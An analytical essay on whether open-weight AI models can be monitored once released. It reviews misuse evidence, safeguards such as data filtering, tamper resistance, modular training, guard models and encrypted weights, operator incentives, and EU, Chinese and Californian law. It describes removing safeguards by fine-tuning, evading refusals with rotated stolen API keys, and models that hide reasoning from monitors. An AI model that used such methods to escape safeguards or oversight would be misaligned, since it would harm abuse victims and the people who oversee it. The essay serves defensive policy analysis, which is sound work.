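A developer has no logs of use it can't see, so evidence of that use has to come from elsewhere. In the gravest case, it comes from the output. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They draw on several sources, including 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. The finding doesn't show how many people make this material, or how much of it goes unnoticed because it never circulates.

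Some operators apparently don't look for this abuse, even though they could. A participant in the NIST workshops said that many organisations were not monitoring for it, although people can fine-tune models to produce it.

Modified text models provide weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and they cite research that identified variants built for malicious tasks. The existence of these models shows that people want models that don't refuse, but it is poor evidence of how people use them, because refusals may frustrate novelists and security researchers as well as criminals.

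The most detailed glimpse of private use came from someone who also used a closed model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

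Other reports the user pasted in described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI then searched the public internet and found posts that matched the Takaichi campaign and used one of its hashtags. The posts had almost no audience, and according to the user, social media companies removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

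OpenAI knew about the local models only because the user mentioned them. It saw none of the requests sent to them, and its account doesn't establish whether they were used to help plan this campaign or for something else. The case is good evidence that a well-resourced group combined monitored and unmonitored models, but it can't show how common this is.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also complicates the fifth premise, that the people who most need watching are the least likely to choose a monitored model. It describes two more groups, probably operating from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so they had to hide their location. They could have used Chinese open-weight models instead, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't. Quality or habit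 may sometimes matter more to such users than privacy.

### What closed platforms catch and miss

A sceptic might argue that little is lost when weights are published, because the developers of closed models miss a great deal of abuse anyway. The developers' own threat reports partly support this, though they also record successes in catching abuse.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the roughly twenty months to October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, which let investigators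 trace them to a single Claude account. Anthropic removed the account before the network had built a real audience.

An outsider could have noticed the shared hosting too, but Anthropic also had the agency's instructions to Claude, which included rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. If the agency had run a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody outside the agency would have had those instructions, and there would have been no account to close.

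Other operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took an API key (a code that identifies a paying customer's software) from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. Criminals from the same circle stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A lone activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases.

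Stolen keys defeat refusal because the abuse appears under a legitimate customer's name. The activist switched between several keys so the requests would blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

Monitoring also needed outside help. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. Once an influence operation starts publishing, Anthropic can no longer follow it from its own records. Bans don't always keep offenders out either. OpenAI describes a probable Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban, and reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models.

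The reports show that monitoring sometimes works and is often late, but readers can't work out from them what share of abuse it detects or stops. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and neither company can count the abuse it failed to notice.

Detection is still useful when it comes late. When Anthropic found the ShinyHunters accounts, it banned them, alerted victims and the authorities, and added measures to detect the same people if they returned. A company can also cancel a stolen key, which would not stop someone running a downloaded model. If the activist had used a downloaded model, the campaign might have gone more slowly, because the best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, but no developer could have ended it after a month. The sceptic is right that closed platforms give patchy protection, so less is lost by publishing weights than if those platforms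 caught everything. The loss is largest in the case of abusers who would otherwise have used a closed model and been caught.

Monitoring was only one of the obstacles these users faced. The propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead. A refusal like that can come from a model's training, in which case the behavior remains in every copy of the weights until someone removes it.

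## Can a safeguard travel inside the weights?

If the propagandist in the Central African Republic had used a downloaded model with the same training as Claude, the model would still have refused, but any record of the request would have stayed on the propagandist's computer.

A refusal limits what a model does, whereas monitoring lets someone else know what a person tried to do with it. The argument's fourth premise, that nothing in the weights can compel an operator to keep a monitor, is only about monitoring. Most research on safeguards for open-weight models is about limiting what the models do. A very good limit would reduce the need for monitoring, but it wouldn't make monitoring easier.

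### Why weights can't report to anyone

Weights are only numbers, so they can't open a network connection or write to a log. A developer could train a model to produce a warning whenever a request looked dangerous, but the warning would reach the runtime as ordinary output, and the operator could delete it.

A limit could support monitoring indirectly if it made the model work only while a monitor was attached. For example, a developer could train the model to answer only requests that carried a code from an approved monitor. Anyone who wanted answers would have a reason to keep the monitor. But the requirement would work only until someone trained it away, as they could any other trained behaviour, or found a way to copy the code.

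The candidates differ in what they limit and in how much they ask of the operator:

| Safeguard | What it limits | Could it support monitoring? | What the operator must leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | What the model knows | No | Nothing, though later training can add the missing knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | How easily others can change the model | Only by protecting a trained condition | The protection, which enough further training can break |
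| Withheld modules | Which capabilities the release contains | Only for capabilities that stay on the developer's servers | Nothing, though later training can add the missing capability |
| Bundled guard model | Which requests and answers get through | Yes | The guard model, the code that calls it and any reporting link |
| Encryption or locked hardware | Who can run the model, and under what conditions | Yes | The lock, which the operator can't remove if it works |

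### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using harmless facts as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each training document for terms on a blocklist and let through those with too few matches, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then read the remaining documents and removed those it flagged as being about the unwanted subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

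O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. They first had to fix the standard test of biothreat knowledge, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. On a version that made the models judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

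The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so a deployer like the travel company could teach its model about flights with less risk of weakening the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse this safeguard would cost less than $100, assuming the person already has suitable training text. They also note that some people would lack the skill. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part. The research dataset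 and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. An agent that can search the web may therefore look up what it was never taught, although a person with the same search tool could find it too.

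The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the method works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no precise knowledge. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

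OpenAI had less success filtering data for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, when it should have been weaker if the cut had worked.

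This is a weaker test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two OpenAI models may differ in other ways. Halving the data on a subject is also much milder than removing nearly all of it, so the result is stronger evidence against light filtering than against filtering in general. A possible consolation, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting the biology data back.

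Later work has made filters more precise. A document may contain a few dangerous sentences among many useful ones, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

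Rathi and Radford also examined a common worry, that removing a subject from a model's training data leaves it unable to recognise which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones.

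Maiwald and colleagues found the same benefit from size in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights and prefer filtering as a safeguard. With viral proteins removed from the training data, going from the smallest model to the largest brought only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. Yet even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights, further training restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it may be higher for larger models, but nobody has shown that it would become prohibitive.

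Filtering the training data requires nothing of the operator, which is its main advantage over runtime safeguards. Hobbyists and fraudsters both get the less knowledgeable model, whether they want it or not, but filtering doesn't make either group easier to monitor.

### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that may already have the unwanted knowledge and tries to make the safeguard hard to undo. Researchers proposed several methods in 2024. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text alone. TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates an attacker's changes during training and adjusts the weights so that those changes have less effect.

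These early methods didn't hold up well. The UK AI Security Institute noted in 2025 that people can remove the safeguards in released models quickly and cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Circuit breaking proved more useful as a supplement to filtering, because it could stop a model from using a dangerous passage that someone gave it, which filtering can't do. However, no defence in the study withstood every attack.

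Part of the problem is how researchers measure resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of evaluation, in which each study chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

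*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets a harder goal than earlier defences, which it says mainly tried to preserve refusals or general safety training. It examines whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring a chosen capability from new data while keeping the model useful for everything else.

A safeguard that nobody could remove from the weights would also help monitoring, because it could protect a condition such as the monitor's code. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. That might deter someone with a passing interest in misuse, but a monitor shouldn't rely on it, because one person who did the work could share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

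### Leaving capabilities out of the release

Filtering gives a developer one model with one set of gaps, so a second version for trusted virologists has to be trained separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which aims to produce both versions in one training run. The method comes from the company AE Studio, with collaborators at Anthropic.

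GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. In an experiment with four subjects, part of the calculation in a layer looks like this:

output = C(x) + m<sub>1</sub>M<sub>1</sub>(x) + m<sub>2</sub>M<sub>2</sub>(x) + m<sub>3</sub>M<sub>3</sub>(x) + m<sub>4</sub>M<sub>4</sub>(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, C is the general core, and M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>4</sub> are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, which allows 16 combinations. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but most of the learning happens in the module. In the main experiment the core was frozen for only about half of such batches, though Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen at that point. After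 training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge.

Roland and colleagues tested a model with 800 million weights on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and used a fifth of the computing that five separately filtered models would need. In runs from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between models with and without knowledge of a subject widened as the models grew.

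GRAM did especially well when the training data was badly labelled. With only half the data labelled, a GRAM model without its modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this. The result is encouraging because labelling at scale is expensive, but the model still performed far better on the removed subjects than one with no knowledge of them would.

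The durability test was also lighter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, giving the simulated attacker about half a million tokens rather than some 300 million. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from a better-equipped attacker. They measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did real tasks, and they don't know how the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

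For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved virologists and log every request. Modular training could therefore bring the most dangerous uses back under monitoring, but only if the capabilities they require stay closed. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that open-weight models are hard to guard and monitor, and mentioned modular training as a promising way to make them safer. The evidence so far suggests that it might help guard them.

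*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes using a model's modules to monitor it. The paper responds to the problem that monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. Watts and Sokol suggest a model that sends each token through specialised modules as needed. A monitor could observe which modules were active and raise an alarm if, say, the virology module and the parts used for deception were active at the same time. The paper proposes experiments but does not report any.

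If the design worked, the model would produce evidence about its own activity that it couldn't easily hide. But the evidence would exist only while the model was running, and the runtime would have to read it and pass it on. An operator could run the same weights without checking the evidence. A developer would also have to decide whether to include a virology module, which can give a warning only if it is present, but publishing it gives everyone the capability.

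### Guard models beside the weights

A bundled guard model is a separate model distributed with the main one, and it usually runs twice for each request, once on the user's message and once on the answer. It can restrict more than filtering the training data does, because it can block an answer whether the information came from training or from a document the user supplied.

Guard models also suit monitoring much better than the methods above, because each check produces a verdict. The runtime could save the verdicts or send the worrying ones to a person. This might be valuable for the wholesaler's accounts agent, and the developer would have saved the company some work by supplying the guard model ready to use.

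These benefits require the operator's runtime to load a second set of weights, call them at the right moments, act on the results and stay connected to whoever receives the reports. An operator can easily skip all this, so Casper and colleagues exclude such filters from their list of safeguards with distinct value for open-weight models. *Gradient Sealing* likewise finds that guard models are useful in deployment but offer no protection against changes to the main model's weights.

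The UK AI Security Institute still sees good uses for safeguards built into the weights, such as preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving other developers something to build on. These uses all involve operators who want the protection or don't bother to remove it.

### Locked and encrypted weights

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that a developer could publish the weights as a locked file instead of in a form that anyone can run. The developer could then make running a monitor one of the conditions for opening the file.

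Tse and colleagues describe encrypting the weights and managing the keys inside the processor, so that the model runs only after authorised decryption. Suppose Z.AI released its next model this way. Before handing over a key, Z.AI's server could check that the travel company was running an approved runtime with a monitor switched on. If the company removed the monitor, the next check would fail and the model would stop. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines but requires specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford.

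A second approach, homomorphic encryption, needs no trusted machine at the user's end. It allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep for itself the ability to encrypt inputs. Anyone could hold the file, but every request would have to go through the developer first, who could record or refuse it. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than even a model that runs on a laptop may have.

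A third option is to publish most of the model and keep some layers on the developer's server. The user's machine must then contact the server for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and that nobody yet knows how large it must be to keep a frontier model safe.

None of these is ready for a frontier model, but the objection is about what is possible in principle, and it is correct that a file can be built so that using it requires a monitor. However, Casper and colleagues add that such releases aren't open-weight in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently.

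Locked files can reasonably be excluded from the premise. Open weights are hard to govern because an operator can run them without anyone's permission, and locking the file takes that ability away. The developer can again see use, refuse a user and withdraw the model, so it is offering something close to a closed service that runs on the customer's machine. With a small correction, the premise is that nothing in weights that an operator *can run independently* can compel that operator to keep a monitor.

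A lock would also remove much of what draws people to open weights. The hospital would have to connect its isolated network to a key server or renew its permission some other way. Customers who turned to Chinese models after the Fable 5 shutdown would again depend on a company that could cut them off. The fraudster would certainly prefer an unlocked rival, and many of these customers might too.

A lock that decrypts the weights for use would also fail if someone managed to copy the decrypted weights, because the copy would be an ordinary open-weight model without the lock or the monitor.

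Casper and colleagues therefore treat these methods as possible steps toward a full release. A developer could spend some months watching how people use a locked model and improve its safeguards before publishing the plain weights. After that, the developer would depend on operators for any further information.

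## Who monitors by choice, and whom the law can oblige

The developer of a published model depends on its operators for information, and according to the fifth premise, the operators who most need watching are the least likely to provide it. That premise is about operators' motives, which differ between a bank and a fraud ring, and which a law can sometimes change.

### Reasons to keep a monitor or drop it

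A monitor burdens even an operator who wants one. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control system that their company, Aurite AI, is running in private pilots, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. Every action has to wait for a decision, and every agent needs a helper program running beside it to prove its identity. If the system breaks down, it refuses all actions instead of letting them through unchecked. Tallam's engine needed only microseconds per decision, so a wholesaler would probably worry less about delay than about a breakdown on the day its invoices fall due.

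A monitor also has to see data to judge it. To decide whether a payment is acceptable, it may need the amount and the recipient's name. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing every action that isn't expressly allowed doesn't limit how much data the monitor receives. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, their system records the names of the data fields but not their contents, because it can't tell which contents are sensitive.

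Operators differ in how much these costs matter to them and in what they get in return. The entries below are inferences from each operator's position, not survey results.

| Motive | Regulated company | Small business | Hobbyist | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Has staff to run a monitor | May have nobody to run one | Pays in spare time | Could afford one, but has little use for it |
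| Speed | Can accept some delay | Fears an outage most | Notices any slowdown on a laptop | Gains nothing from waiting |
| Privacy | Needs records, but has to protect them | Worries about customers' data | May run the model at home for this very reason | Treats a record as evidence against it |
| Liability | Can use records to show that it took care | The same, if anyone sues | Seldom thinks about it | Would be helping the prosecutor |
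| Insurance | An insurer can ask for records | An insurer can ask, if the business has cover | Unlikely to matter | Doesn't apply |
| Customers | Can write monitoring into contracts | Larger clients may insist on it | Has none | Prefer that no record exists |

The regulated company has the most reasons to keep a monitor and the criminal group has almost none, as the premise implies. The small business and the hobbyist are harder to classify. Both have little to hide but might drop a monitor because it was a nuisance.

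The work discussed so far cannot settle the matter. Oswal and Cadeddu say they have no measured outcomes across a population of deployments, and neither they nor Rao and colleagues report what share of self-run models have a monitor, either overall or among abusive ones.

Some abusers choose monitored services anyway, as OpenAI's reports showed. Others may well monitor their own operations. The campaign against Takaichi produced status reports, so someone in it wanted to know what the others were doing. Such a group refuses monitoring that informs outsiders.

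Willingness can also vary inside one organisation. Oswal and Cadeddu note that anyone in a company who can call an API can create an agent, and that a control system that covers only the agents it knows about covers "the compliant subset". If registering an agent takes too long, employees will run it outside the system. To find such agents, they suggest comparing several sources, for instance by looking for a running program that holds a login but appears in none of the company's code. They have written software for this but haven't yet connected it to their live system. A company can at least search its own network this way, while a government can't easily search every home.

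### A thousand invented deployments

An example with invented figures shows why overall coverage can be misleading. Suppose an open-weight model has 1,000 deployments, of which 50 are abusive. Operators keep a monitor on 90% of the ordinary deployments and 10% of the abusive ones, which makes 855 ordinary and 5 abusive deployments with a monitor. Coverage is 86% overall but only 10% among the deployments that matter most.

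In general, if *a* is the share of deployments that are abusive, and *k*<sub>o</sub> and *k*<sub>a</sub> are the shares of ordinary and abusive operators who keep the monitor, then

coverage = (1 − *a*) × *k*<sub>o</sub> + *a* × *k*<sub>a</sub>

Because *a* is small, what the abusers do hardly affects the total. Coverage would be 85.5% if all 50 dropped the monitor and 90.5% if all 50 kept it. A government that knew only the overall figure could not tell whether the abusers had kept the monitor.

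Of the 140 unmonitored deployments, 95 are ordinary and 45 are abusive, so about a third are abusive, compared with one in twenty overall. A list of their operators would give investigators useful leads, although about two thirds of the people on it would have done nothing wrong. But these operators send no reports, so someone would have to find them by other means.

A runtime's default settings matter to the extent that abusers are careless or unskilled. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers by skill and resources. Those in the lowest tier don't modify the weights, and they rely on existing runtimes and ready-made tools for getting around safeguards. If a popular runtime came with a monitor switched on, many of these people would presumably leave it on.

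The table below splits the 50 abusive deployments into careless and determined ones. Its figures are based on the assumption that 70% of the careless abusers and none of the determined ones keep a monitor that is on by default.

| Invented case | Ordinary deployments monitored (of 950) | Abusive deployments monitored (of 50) | Coverage of all deployments | Coverage of abusive ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
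| Starting example | 855 | 5 | 86.0% | 10% |
| Off by default, and few people add it | 190 | 1 | 19.1% | 2% |
| On by default; 30 careless abusers, 20 determined | 855 | 21 | 87.6% | 42% |
| On by default; 10 careless abusers, 40 determined | 855 | 7 | 86.2% | 14% |
| 30 careless, 20 determined, but a version without the monitor is easy to find | 855 | 3 | 85.8% | 6% |

With the monitor on by default, overall coverage varies by no more than two percentage points across the cases, but coverage of abuse ranges from 6% to 42%. The 6% case assumes that only 10% of careless abusers keep the monitor, because someone more skilled has published a version without it. A default helps less if that version is as easy to download as the original.

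Counting deployments also overstates the benefit of the default if determined abusers do more damage than careless ones. In the 42% case, if each of the 20 determined abusers causes ten times as much harm as a careless one, the total harm is 30 + 200 = 230 units. The monitored deployments account for 21 of those units, or 9%.

Where the reports go also matters. If a careless abuser runs the model at home and the log stays on the same computer, nobody else sees it. A runtime that sent reports to an outsider by default would fix this, but it would alarm the many people who run models at home for privacy, and they would turn the reporting off or choose another runtime.

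Defaults probably do the most good when the operator is honest and the abuser is one of its users. Suppose the travel company leaves a bundled guard model on because it was on by default, and a customer tries to get the booking assistant to write phishing emails. The guard model blocks the attempt and reports it to the company, which has good reason to act on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

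A legal duty can give the small business a reason to monitor, but only if an authority can find the business and would notice if it ignored the duty.

The EU's AI Act defines some terms differently from their use above. Its "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional, so the hobbyist isn't one. Its "provider" is anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that builds a tool for its own staff from a downloaded model can be both.

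The duties closest to runtime monitoring apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit assessment or law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and to keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately.

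None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. It moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Other parts of the Act kept their timetable. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, these include the transparency rules and the EU AI Office's power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers, both of which apply from August 2026.

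Even when fully in force, the high-risk duties won't cover most of the deployments in this discussion. Neither the wholesaler's invoice agent nor the travel company's booking assistant is on the high-risk list, although the assistant's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The list classifies systems by the setting in which people use them, not by what the underlying model could do, so the logging duty doesn't apply to a system that answers questions about hotels, even if its model could help someone attack a power station.

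If the wholesaler instead ranked job applicants with a tool it had built on a downloaded model, it would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Its own engineers would have to add the logging, because no vendor would have supplied it.

| Duty | Who has it | Could an authority find them? | Would it notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build logging into a high-risk system | The provider | Usually, if the system is on sale; less easily if it is for internal use | During an inspection, or after a complaint |
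| Monitor the system and keep its logs | The organisation using it | Often, since a rejected applicant knows who rejected them | Mostly after something has gone wrong |
| Track and report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Yes, there are few of them | With difficulty, because the developer may not hear of the incident either |
| Take on a provider's duties after major changes | Whoever made the changes | Only if they offer the result openly | With difficulty, since the changes may not show from outside |

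The authority's best chance is with organisations that make decisions about people who can complain. Even then, an applicant who complains that a decision was unfair can't see whether the company kept its logs.

A company could also falsify its logs after the event. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that their signed records, like Tallam's, don't prevent this if the operator controls the signing key. Only someone with an earlier copy would notice, and a regulator that first asks for the logs after an accident doesn't have one.

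A fraudster commits crimes that carry far heavier penalties than failing to keep logs, so a logging duty is unlikely to deter them. It could give prosecutors an additional charge if it applied.

#### Exemptions for open source

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to meet its transparency rules. Being open source would therefore not exempt the wholesaler's recruitment tool.

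A separate exemption covers developers of general-purpose models. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and use, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for businesses building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify.

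This exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a set threshold for training compute. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. But the duty to report incidents works best for a company that can see how its model is used. Z.AI could learn of an incident at the travel company only if the travel company, a victim or a journalist told it.

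The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A developer that declines to sign it must still comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers developers of systemic-risk models and focuses on assessment before release, with some continuing monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Özcan and colleagues find that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models and encourages their developers to rely on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on them.

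#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes another company's AI can inherit that company's duties. This happens if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify one substantially, or repurpose a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk use. If the travel company adapted its booking assistant to screen applicants for guide jobs, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changed the weights.

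A different test applies to general-purpose models. According to Tse and colleagues, the modifier becomes the provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rule of thumb, that this happens when the modifier uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that would be more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

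The rule sensibly exempts ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents. It also exempts most people who remove safeguards, since even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used far less than a third of the compute of a training run. The compute threshold is only indicative, so an authority could argue that such a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk despite using little compute. The authority would then have to find whoever made the change, who may have published the result under a false name.

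#### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability, unlike a duty to keep logs, gives the person harmed a reason to look for whoever caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so victims can claim for damage caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It still covers a company that sells an assistant built on free weights.

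*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes to build on the directive by making commercial distributors of open-weight models bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm. For now, Tse and colleagues regard responsibility as unsettled when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. If a fraudster has stripped the safeguards from a model, the victim might have a clear claim against the fraudster without knowing their name or address, and only a doubtful claim against the developer, whose identity is known.

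The prospect of a lawsuit can also make the small business more or less willing to keep records. Good records would help it defend itself, but they might show that it ignored warnings. A business that expects its records to hurt its case may prefer to keep none unless a law requires them.

### China's framework and California's law

China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. It covers weaknesses in both closed and open models. According to the framework, the makers of closed models set the safety rules by themselves, and outsiders find these models hard to audit. For open models, it lists removable safeguards and copies that nobody can repair all at once.

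TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidelines for operating an AI application. These guidelines address operators in general, whereas the EU's duties depend on a list of high-risk settings. Tse and colleagues add that the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell people who download a model about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses.

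*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), a Chinese state radio report, says companies should build safety into every stage from design to operation and retirement. An official interviewed for the report described a system of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks are a more promising way to find missing monitoring than waiting for complaints, but regulators can only check companies they know about.

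The framework is also guidance rather than law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, described the previous version as "not a binding regulatory document", though one that might foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 similarly aims to build consensus on good practice. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, though an operator who does so may breach some other Chinese rule.

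As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act binds developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish information about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

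The state can easily find such companies, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes a breach more likely to come to light. But the law does not require a business that only runs a downloaded model to monitor it. California's duty to report incidents, like the EU's, depends on the developer hearing about the incident.

### What happens to licence terms

A developer can try to impose duties on users through a model's licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) distinguishes several types of licence. The terms for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models restrict how people may use, share and sell them. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people use and change a model but prohibit certain harmful uses, and generally require anyone who publishes a modified version to pass on those prohibitions. Permissive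 licences such as Apache 2.0 impose few conditions.

OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 license for gpt-oss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can therefore run these models on isolated, classified networks with no relationship with OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate". Although the government is a lawful and identifiable operator, OpenAI has no contractual say in whether the government monitors the models.

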